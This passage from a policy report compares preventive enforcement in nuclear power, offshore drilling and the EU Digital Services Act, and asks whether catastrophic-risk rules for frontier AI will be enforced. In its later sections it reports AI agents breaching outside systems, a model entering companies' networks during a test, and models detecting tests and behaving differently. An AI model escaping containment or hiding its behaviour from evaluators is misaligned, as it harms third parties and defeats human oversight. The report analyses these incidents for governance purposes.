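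Judges would also be setting safety rules one defendant at a time. If Bonta wins an order specifying how OpenAI must isolate its test environments, Anthropic and Google will learn what one court considers careful, but they won't have to take the same measures unless a legislature writes them into law or the state sues them too.

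## How preventive duties fared in other fields

American regulators of nuclear reactors and offshore oil wells have tried for decades to prevent disasters that may never happen. The European Commission has a shorter record under the EU's law on online platforms, but that law resembles the AI Act more closely.

### Resident inspectors and graded findings

A company can't run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States until it convinces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant is safe and receives a licence. AI developers need no such permission in the EU or California, so regulators there may have to build a case against a model that already has paying customers.

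The NRC also stations its own employees, called *resident inspectors*, at the plants full time. They watch tests, read maintenance records and walk through the plant without waiting for a complaint. The agency began the programme in the late 1970s and extended it to every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

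Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has graded many of its findings by how much a fault raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Added probability of core damage per year | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the fault under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
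| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A wider extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A much longer inspection of how the company runs the plant |

The colour grade largely determines the next step, so an inspector who finds a serious fault doesn't have to persuade her superiors to escalate, as the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had to. The grades also let the NRC act on a danger far too unlikely to meet the new standard for an "unsafe or unsound" banking practice.

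The Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska shows that a regulator can enforce a duty against a rare event before the event occurs. NRC inspectors doubted that the plant's defences, which relied partly on sandbags, could withstand a flood of 1,014 feet above sea level, the height the plant was supposed to survive. The owner disputed the finding, but the NRC rated it yellow in October 2010 and the owner improved the defences. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant and rose to about 1,007 feet. The reactor, already shut down for refuelling, stayed safe. The old defences might also have held at that height, so the case doesn't prove that the finding prevented an accident.

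In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a red finding to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama over a failed valve in a backup cooling system. No accident had occurred, but a long series of inspections followed.

Nuclear plants must report serious events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours, and explain many of them in writing within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports and estimates how close the worst events came to damaging a reactor core. A plant may have to report a failed safety system even if the system wasn't needed at the time, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm.

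### Davis-Besse

This system nearly failed at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In early 2001, operators of another plant found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. Coolant can leak through such cracks, and the boric acid in it corrodes steel. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down but accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

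In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the vessel's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back coolant at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, sixty times the threshold for a red finding.

The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the decision was based on safety. To get its licence, FirstEnergy had needed to prove that the plant was safe. If the Inspector General was right, the burden of proof shifted to the NRC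 once the reactor was running.

The seven-week delay probably mattered less than the years in which everyone missed the corrosion. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had seen signs of it but not recognised their importance, partly because they considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections. The auditors found that the risk estimate behind the delay was flawed and that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown. Even resident inspectors depend on what the company tells them and on knowing which signs to worry about.

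The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine until then but less than 1 percent of what the company spent while the NRC kept the reactor closed.

The independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not guaranteed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide licence applications within fixed deadlines of at most 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

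### Offshore drilling before and after 2010

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and policed their safety. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the agency's interest in revenue had compromised safety.

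The MMS was also short of inspectors. A review board in the Interior Department, the agency's parent, counted about 55 for roughly 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf. Inspectors visited drilling rigs more often. One inspected the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, and found no violations.

Companies needed a permit for each well, so the MMS, like the NRC, could refuse permission in advance. It often lacked the expertise to use that power well. On 16 April BP submitted a revised plan for temporarily closing the Macondo well, and the agency approved it the same day. The procedure included a *negative pressure test*, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. Federal rules neither required the test nor explained how to do it. The crew misread the results a few hours before the blowout.

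Many of the agency's technical rules came from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote standards for the industry and also lobbied for it. The presidential commission thought these standards had come to reflect what the least ambitious companies would accept. In 1991 the MMS proposed requiring companies to run a systematic safety programme, but the industry preferred a voluntary one, and the programme stayed voluntary until after the disaster.

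BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is an example of compliance on paper. It listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there, and named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. The federal Minerals Management Service approved the plan, evidently without reading it closely.

The MMS had warnings before Macondo. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009. In 2003 the agency tried to make companies report more indicators of risk, but the White House opposed the requirement, according to the presidential commission. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, had a similar near miss in the North Sea four months before the explosion and didn't pass the lessons on to the rig's crew.

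The agency's fines were too small to change decisions on a rig. The maximum was $35,000 per day for each violation, while the Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $1 million a day to operate. If skipping a safety step saved one day, a fine would have offset only 3.5 percent of the savings, even if BP was certain to receive it. The disaster is also a problem for any theory that relies on liability alone. BP had the assets to pay for enormous harm, and eventually paid more than $60 billion. Under Shavell's model, such a company should take more care than a poor one, but BP still accepted a badly tested well.

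The Interior Department acted quickly after the disaster. By October 2011 it had split the MMS into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. It also made safety programmes compulsory and tightened its drilling rules, and the new safety bureau later set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. But the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2016 that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight. The department adopted stricter well-control rules that year, loosened them in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

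European experience suggests that better regulation might have helped sooner. The presidential commission found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had required operators to make a detailed case for the safety of each installation, but that reform also followed a disaster, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The difference in death rates may have other causes, and ordinary accidents are an imperfect guide to the risk of a blowout.

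### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) closely resemble those in the AI Act, although the DSA has no licences or resident inspectors. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining systemic risk* that Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess, and then reduce, the risks that arise from how companies build their services and how people use them. The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10 percent of the population. Peers (2026) notes that the Commission itself enforces these duties, as it does the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

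The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act was for breaking three transparency duties, not for failures on systemic risk. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission fined the social network X on 5 December 2025 because its paid "blue checkmark" misled users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

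The later cases have mainly concerned systemic risk. The table combines the European Commission's enforcement log with its more recent announcements, up to 5 December 2026. A *preliminary finding* is a formal accusation that the company can still answer.

| Date | Company | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency and user rights** | | | |
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access |
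| 5 December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments | Advertising archive |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Binding commitments | Reporting illegal content and appealing decisions |
| **Systemic risk, including the protection of children** | | | |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
| 26 March 2026 | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX | Preliminary findings | Children's access to pornography |
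| 29 April 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Users under 13 |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Poor assessment of illegal products |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Poor assessment and reduction of illegal products |
| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Protection of children |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Harmful "rabbit holes" in its feed |
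| 17 November 2026 | Temu | Preliminary finding | Weak measures against illegal products |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements |

The division is approximate because the DSA imposes a separate duty to protect minors, and some of the cases about children may rest partly on it. The Commission has also accepted plans from X and Temu to correct the breaches it fined them for.

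Two of the three fines, worth €750 million of the €870 million total, were for failing to assess or reduce systemic risk. They are the best evidence so far that the Commission will enforce a preventive duty, and they count against Edelman's prediction that regulators will settle for complete paperwork. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, was fined €200 million even though it had written a risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company based the assessment on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. When an independent organisation bought goods on Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had small parts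 that could choke a child.

The AliExpress fine went further, because it also covered the measures the company took. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes these as ineffective. AliExpress had already made binding commitments in June 2025, but they didn't cover assessing or reducing the risk from illegal products, according to CDE Almería. Jahangir (2026) reported that the company called the fine disproportionate and was reviewing its options.

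These cases still took a long time. The first platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the first fine over systemic risk came 33 months later. Temu's case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, and AliExpress's took 28.

#### Acting before the harm

The Commission moved much faster in its earlier case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The DSA requires a platform to assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain without this assessment. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. By 5 August the Commission had made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU legally binding.

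The case took 105 days and ended without a fine, but it may be the DSA's clearest success at prevention. It was also unusually easy, because anyone could see the launch, the required assessment was missing, and TikTok could remove one feature without closing its main service.

Most of the other cases concern harm that was already widespread. The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements drew on complaints from national regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual assessments, but it remained largely unchanged. If the finding stands, the Commission had four years of documents describing the problem while millions of deceptive advertisements ran.

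Frequent harm is also much easier to prove with a test. If a share p of products is dangerous, the chance that a sample of n products includes at least one dangerous item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of cases that go wrong | Chance of seeing one in 20 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | About 30,000 |

Testers who bought twenty chargers from a marketplace where 30 percent are dangerous would almost certainly find a dangerous one. If they ran twenty trials of an AI model that escapes its controls once in 10,000 runs, they would almost certainly miss the failure. Testers can improve their odds by creating the conditions in which a failure is most likely, but only if they know what those conditions are. The NRC partly avoids this problem by estimating how often each component fails and calculating the probability that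 several fail together. That method relies on decades of data on parts such as valves and pumps, and engineers have nothing comparable for loss of control of AI.

The DSA does cover one large and infrequent harm, election manipulation. The Commission opened a case in December 2024 over TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of manipulation on the platform. Nearly two years later, none of the known preliminary findings against TikTok concerns elections. Proving that a platform neglected such a risk is probably harder than testing whether a toy is safe, and any finding would be highly controversial politically.

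#### Which companies paid

Politics may also have affected the choice of cases. Both fines over systemic risk fell on Chinese marketplaces, while Meta has so far received only preliminary findings on such risk. Illegal products are easy to buy and test, which may explain the difference without any political motive. But the Commission knows that the US government objects to fines on American companies. In September 2026, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced that the US government wanted to support X's attempt to have its fine annulled. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Its later findings against Meta suggest that the pressure has not stopped it from accusing American companies.

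The courts have not yet decided how much the DSA's risk duties require. In July the Commission told Meta it should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis is contestable and that the finding is better understood as a strategic and symbolic act. A platform can argue that a duty to reduce risk leaves it free to choose how. AI developers could make the same argument if the AI Office demanded a particular safeguard.

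OpenAI will soon have to comply with both laws. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine. The duties normally begin four months after designation, so OpenAI should have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks under the DSA from around the end of December.

### The fields compared

| | US nuclear power | Offshore drilling before 2010 | Offshore drilling after the reforms | DSA |
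|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before operation | Licence for each plant | Lease and well permits, often with little scrutiny | Lease and well permits under stricter rules | None, but companies must assess important new features first |
| On-site inspection | Resident inspectors | Periodic visits by a small staff | Periodic visits by a larger staff | The Commission can inspect premises but has no permanent inspectors there |
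| Funding | Mostly fees from the industry, within a budget set by Congress | Mainly public money | Public money and inspection fees | Annual fees from the platforms |
| Independence | Separate commission, though exposed to presidential pressure | Same agency collected revenue | Separate safety bureau within the Interior Department | Part of the Commission, a political body |
| Reporting of near misses | Compulsory and mostly public | Some incidents, with weak follow-up | Some compulsory reports and a confidential system | No general duty |

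The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems to have succeeded where the Minerals Management Service (MMS) failed because it had enough trained people at the plants to find faults, and a scale for deciding what to do next. The power to require permission in advance doesn't explain the difference, because the MMS had that power and used it badly. Industry funding doesn't explain it either, since the NRC depends on fees from the companies it regulates, while the MMS relied mainly on public money and still put revenue ahead of safety. The Digital Services Act cases suggest that a regulator can manage without staff permanently on site if it can test the product itself.

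Three cases can't establish which of these features matters most, since the fields differ in nearly all of them at once. The selection also favours dramatic cases. Deepwater Horizon is famous because the well blew out, and other weak regulators may have avoided disaster by luck. Looking at civil aviation, chemical plants or medicines might lead to different conclusions.

Another problem with copying the NRC is that reforms like these have tended to follow disasters. The NRC placed resident inspectors at every plant only after Three Mile Island, and the US created a separate safety bureau for offshore drilling only after Macondo. The EU wrote the DSA's risk duties without waiting for a single great disaster, but the harms the Commission has punished under them were already common. The NRC has also had decades to study reactors whose basic designs have changed slowly. A regulator of advanced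 AI would have to learn from near misses in one model before developers replaced it with the next.

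## Whether the past record predicts enforcement of catastrophic-risk rules

The past record seems to give a simple reason to expect little enforcement of catastrophic-risk provisions:

1. Regulators mostly pursue breaches that people can see, that officials can prove and that somebody complains about.
2. Until a disaster happens, breaches of catastrophic-risk provisions usually have none of these features.
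3. Regulators will therefore leave most of these breaches alone until after a disaster.

Similar doubts predate the AI Act. After studying a draft in 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung warned that breaches might be much harder to detect than breaches of the GDPR. Most companies would assess their own high-risk systems, national authorities would not have to investigate complaints, and the European Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra staff. The draft allowed large fines, but Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure that regulators would have the resources to find and punish violations. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung later argued that the final Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight.

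Both papers mainly cover the systems that national authorities supervise. A different body enforces the rules for the most advanced models, but those rules rely on companies' own assessments at least as much.

Other critics think the EU could still enforce these rules. Risto Uuk wants the Commission to go beyond information requests, as do the signatories of the November 2026 open letter to the European Council. Uuk's newsletter attributes the letter to The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Such demands make sense only if the Commission can do more than it has done.

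### Which breaches regulators pursue

The record of data protection authorities and of New York's hiring-law agency is strong evidence that regulators pursue what others bring to their attention. Ease of proof seems to matter less, since data protection authorities fine far more companies for security failures than for missing impact assessments, even though a missing assessment is easier to prove.

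But nuclear inspectors at Fort Calhoun and bank examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found dangerous faults without waiting for a complaint, and the Commission used test purchases against Temu. In all three cases, officials could visit the company regularly or have its products tested. The claim therefore describes regulators that wait for complaints much better than those with access. Access isn't always enough, though. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though examiners had found its faults.

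### What outsiders can see before a disaster

The incidents of summer 2026 cast doubt on the widely accepted view that catastrophic-risk breaches are invisible before they do harm, because some of them had victims who could complain. After OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems in May, the registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI maintains that the agents were doing harmless tasks. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Companies in that position have reason to complain and may be able to prove what happened from their logs.

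These near misses reveal only one kind of danger. According to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the risks were then mostly in cybersecurity, but also warned that powerful models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model gives a would-be attacker useful advice about a pathogen and he fails for lack of laboratory skill, nobody is hurt, so nobody complains. The best evidence may be in the developer's chat logs. An escape that stays inside a developer's own network is equally hard for outsiders to see.

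Officials also need a standard for proving that a safeguard is inadequate. In aviation, European rules require each failure that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains. Each such failure would therefore occur, on average, less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability that a model will escape or help build a weapon, and nobody yet knows how to estimate such small probabilities for an AI model.

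Without a standard, developers make many of the important decisions themselves, including what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). They don't have to disclose these as decisions. An official who thinks a developer stopped testing too early therefore has no rule to cite, and may not learn why the developer stopped.

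Better access may not be enough for the most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, starting with a program that American courts use in sentencing. The program's method is a trade secret, but it is simple enough that a statistician could check it if the company had to disclose it. Some recent advanced models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Rost argues that full access to such a model's internal workings and training records doesn't solve this problem. The comparison rests on one person's ratings of the six cases, and Rost acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

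The claim about invisible breaches is therefore partly wrong for cyberattacks and escapes. It remains plausible for biological weapons and for dangers that a model hides during tests, and it may become more accurate as models improve.

### A dozen developers and one enforcer

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if AI regulators faced conditions similar to those earlier regulators faced. One obvious difference is that the GDPR covers millions of organisations, while perhaps a dozen companies develop the models with systemic risk. A regulator that can carry out twelve thorough examinations a year could examine each of those developers annually. If it oversaw a million organisations instead, each would have about a 1 in 83,000 chance of being examined in a given year.

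Repeated examinations also catch some faults that earlier ones missed. If each examination has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a serious fault, the chance of finding it is 66 percent after three examinations and 83 percent after five. These odds are better than those of any preventive duty under the GDPR, but they hold only if the fault stays in place. A developer that releases a new model every few months may have replaced the faulty one before the third examination.

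Deterrence also depends on how often a finding leads to a fine that survives appeal. In the earlier example, a developer would lose €100 million by delaying a release and faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If an examination has a 30 percent chance of finding the missing evaluation, and half of such findings lead to a maximum fine that survives appeal, the probability of punishment is 15 percent, slightly less than the one in six needed to make the delay worthwhile. The AI Office would only have to get slightly better at finding or proving breaches to change the developer's decision.

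The EU also has a single enforcer for these models, the AI Office. Christoph argues that this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung illustrate that problem with a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98 percent of major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. But if the AI Office fails to act on a model, no national authority can take over. Under the GDPR, Italy's authority could block ChatGPT without waiting for anyone else.

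Politicians are giving far more attention to advanced AI than they usually give to preventive duties. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Such attention makes inaction more embarrassing, but it may also steer regulators towards whatever was last in the news. It also fades. For example, the United States loosened its offshore well-control rules nine years after Deepwater Horizon.

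The AI Office's first four months are a poor guide to its later behaviour. According to figures Siegmann and Anderljung collected, data protection authorities issued an estimated 91 fines in the GDPR's first year, but the total had reached 990 by the end of 2021.

### American pressure

Most leading developers are American, and the US government objects to European fines on American technology companies. The Commission, which would impose any fine on OpenAI, also conducts the EU's trade policy, so it would have to deal with any tariff that followed.

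| Date | American action | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published the Code in July |
| August and September 2025 | President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports over foreign digital taxes and rules | Reportedly held back a fine on Google for a few days, then imposed it, at €2.95 billion |
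| December 2025 | After the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened European service companies, and the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton from the country | Opened another case against X in January 2026, over Grok |
| September 2026 | The Justice Department asked to support X's challenge to its fine | Said that it would defend the fine |

American pressure seems to have delayed one fine briefly, and it didn't stop the others. The EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July 2026 alone (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, Associated Press). But pressure would probably have its greatest effect on cases that officials quietly decided not to open, and a list of known disputes can't include those. Uuk summarises a New York Times finding that Ursula von der Leyen and her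 commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

Europe also depends on American models. In June 2026 the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls this a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The restrictions weren't necessarily connected with European regulation, but they showed that the US government can cut off European companies' access to a model. The Commission has to consider this risk before it provokes a dispute.

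Two things may reduce the pressure in a case about safety. California and Florida are already suing OpenAI, and the FTC is investigating it, so a European case about an escaped model would be harder to portray as an attack on American business. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But Congress doesn't control the president's trade threats, and the administration still opposes international AI regulation.

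### Different forecasts for different duties

Catastrophic-risk provisions include duties to publish and report, to keep safeguards adequate, and to hold back a model that is too dangerous. These duties differ in what officials must prove and in what enforcement costs, so a single forecast of enforcement would be misleading.

| Duty | What officials must prove | Most likely outcome | What would count against this forecast |
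|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | The document is missing or incomplete | Regular enforcement, often without a fine | Regulators ignore missing documents for a year or more |
| Report an incident | The company knew about a serious enough incident and stayed silent | Enforcement when an outsider reveals the incident | Regulators uncover and punish unreported incidents by themselves |
| Keep safeguards adequate | The safeguards fell short, although the law sets no precise standard | Cases about containment and security, and few about weapons or training | A penalty for a weak biological evaluation before any harm |
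| Limit or delay a release | The danger justifies the cost | Negotiated delays, with formal orders only after a serious incident | A withdrawal order based on test results alone |

#### Publishing and reporting

There are so few developers that an official could check in a day whether each has published what it must. The AI Office has begun to ask about missing summaries of training data, but California's Attorney General has announced no case over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Christoph warns that the EU could end up with paperwork that satisfies the law but contains nothing useful to regulators about safety. Most of that risk comes from the publishing duties.

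Reporting is harder to enforce. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. The AI Office can challenge a company's decision not to report only if it hears about the incident. It is likely to hear if a model breaks into another company, but unlikely to if the only witnesses work for the developer.

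#### The adequacy of safeguards

The Commission has fined Temu and AliExpress over weak precautions, but in those cases it could point to illegal products on sale. It could show that a developer's containment is too weak by pointing to an escape, or by having an expert break out of the test environment. To show that a developer trained its model badly, or asked the wrong questions in a biology evaluation, the Commission would need specialists who can defend their opinion against the developer's.

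Virkkunen has acknowledged that some models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and time. The Commission has few such specialists. McNeil reports that the AI Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would help, but they couldn't supply the missing standard.

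#### Limits on release

Ordering a model off the market is the strongest measure the Commission has and probably the one it will use least. If withdrawing a popular model would cost its developer and European users €2 billion, and officials think it would lower the chance of a €100 billion disaster by 1 percentage point, the expected benefit is €1 billion and the withdrawal isn't worth its cost. With a 3-point reduction, the expected benefit would be €3 billion and the withdrawal would be justified. Nobody can measure a model's danger precisely enough to distinguish a 1-point reduction from a 3-point one, but users would notice the loss of the model on the first day.

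A regulator in this position will probably negotiate, as the Commission did over TikTok's reward scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to an article that Uuk summarises, so even the threat of a withdrawal could be expensive for them. That gives the Commission some bargaining power beyond the maximum fine. It might therefore succeed in delaying a model's release by a month without issuing a public decision, and a count of public decisions would miss this.

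An order would come too late for some models, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that users can easily remove the safety features and that thousands of versions without them already circulate. A regulator would have to stop a dangerous open-weight model before publication, when it is least clear whether the AI Act applies. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to do so.

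### Remedies and their objections

Each obstacle to enforcement has at least one proposed remedy, and each remedy has a serious drawback.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators depend on companies' own claims | Independent verification | Few people are qualified, and models may behave differently in tests |
| Officials seldom see how a developer works | Embedded inspectors | They may grow too close to the company, and developers abroad may refuse them |
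| Only insiders know about a breach | Whistleblower channels | Informants risk their careers |
| A released model is costly to withdraw | Licensing | It needs a safety standard and may shut out small competitors |
| A disaster would cost more than the company owns | Mandatory insurance | Insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses |
| Breaking the rule is profitable | Larger penalties | They don't make detection more likely |
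| Governments fear acting alone | An international body | The most important countries may not join |

**Independent verification** would help most of the other remedies, because licensing authorities, insurers and courts all need someone who can judge whether a safeguard works. The signatories of the November open letter want the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Claims about computing power are easier to verify, because computing leaves traces in hardware and electricity use. To check a test result, a verifier has to repeat the test, and a model that recognises the test may pass for the wrong reason. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims, which would let outsiders compare developers but wouldn't require anyone to make a safer decision.

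**Embedded inspectors** would watch the work as it happens. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. The obvious model is the nuclear industry's resident inspectors, but their misjudgment of the corrosion at Davis-Besse shows that inspectors on site can still misjudge a hazard. Most of the relevant offices are also in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter them, and the US government might object to foreign officials working close to unreleased models that can carry out cyberattacks.

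Whistleblower channels cost little to run, and the AI Office already has one. They can reveal breaches that leave no trace outside the company, such as a safety test that managers cut short. But staff will only use them if they trust the law to protect them. An engineer in San Francisco may doubt that EU protections apply to her, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, justified or not, won't have encouraged others.

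**Licensing** would put the burden of proof on the developer and let a regulator refuse a model before anyone depends on it. The regulator would still need a standard for what counts as safe enough. Without one, it might approve almost everything, as the offshore regulator approved BP's revised plan the same day, or it might refuse models arbitrarily. OpenAI could also afford an application more easily than a small European competitor could, and a licence required only for release would not address models that escape during testing. The mandatory testing that the 21 countries want is a more modest step, because governments could learn from the results before deciding how much risk to allow.

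**Mandatory insurance** would give private insurers a reason to inspect developers, and it would make developers pay for some of their risk in advance. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing €20 billion in damage, the expected harm is €200 million a year. If insurers cover only the first €1 billion, their expected payout is €10 million a year, so a fair premium would reflect only 5 percent of the expected harm. Insurance also covers only what the developer legally owes, so without clear liability rules a compulsory policy might cover very little. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act, according to Uuk.

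An international body could reduce the fear that strict enforcement only helps foreign competitors. The open letter supports Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Virkkunen expects reluctant countries to change their minds fairly soon, but the American and Chinese governments have both rejected calls to slow development. A body without those two governments could share expertise and test results among its members, but it would have little influence over the companies that matter most.

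Larger penalties are the easiest remedy to write into a law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill introduced by US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost a developer $91 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But if delaying a release would lose the developer $100 million, a single violation would have to last 400 days for the fines to cancel the gain from not delaying, even if the regulator discovered it at once, and by then the developer would probably have moved on to another model.
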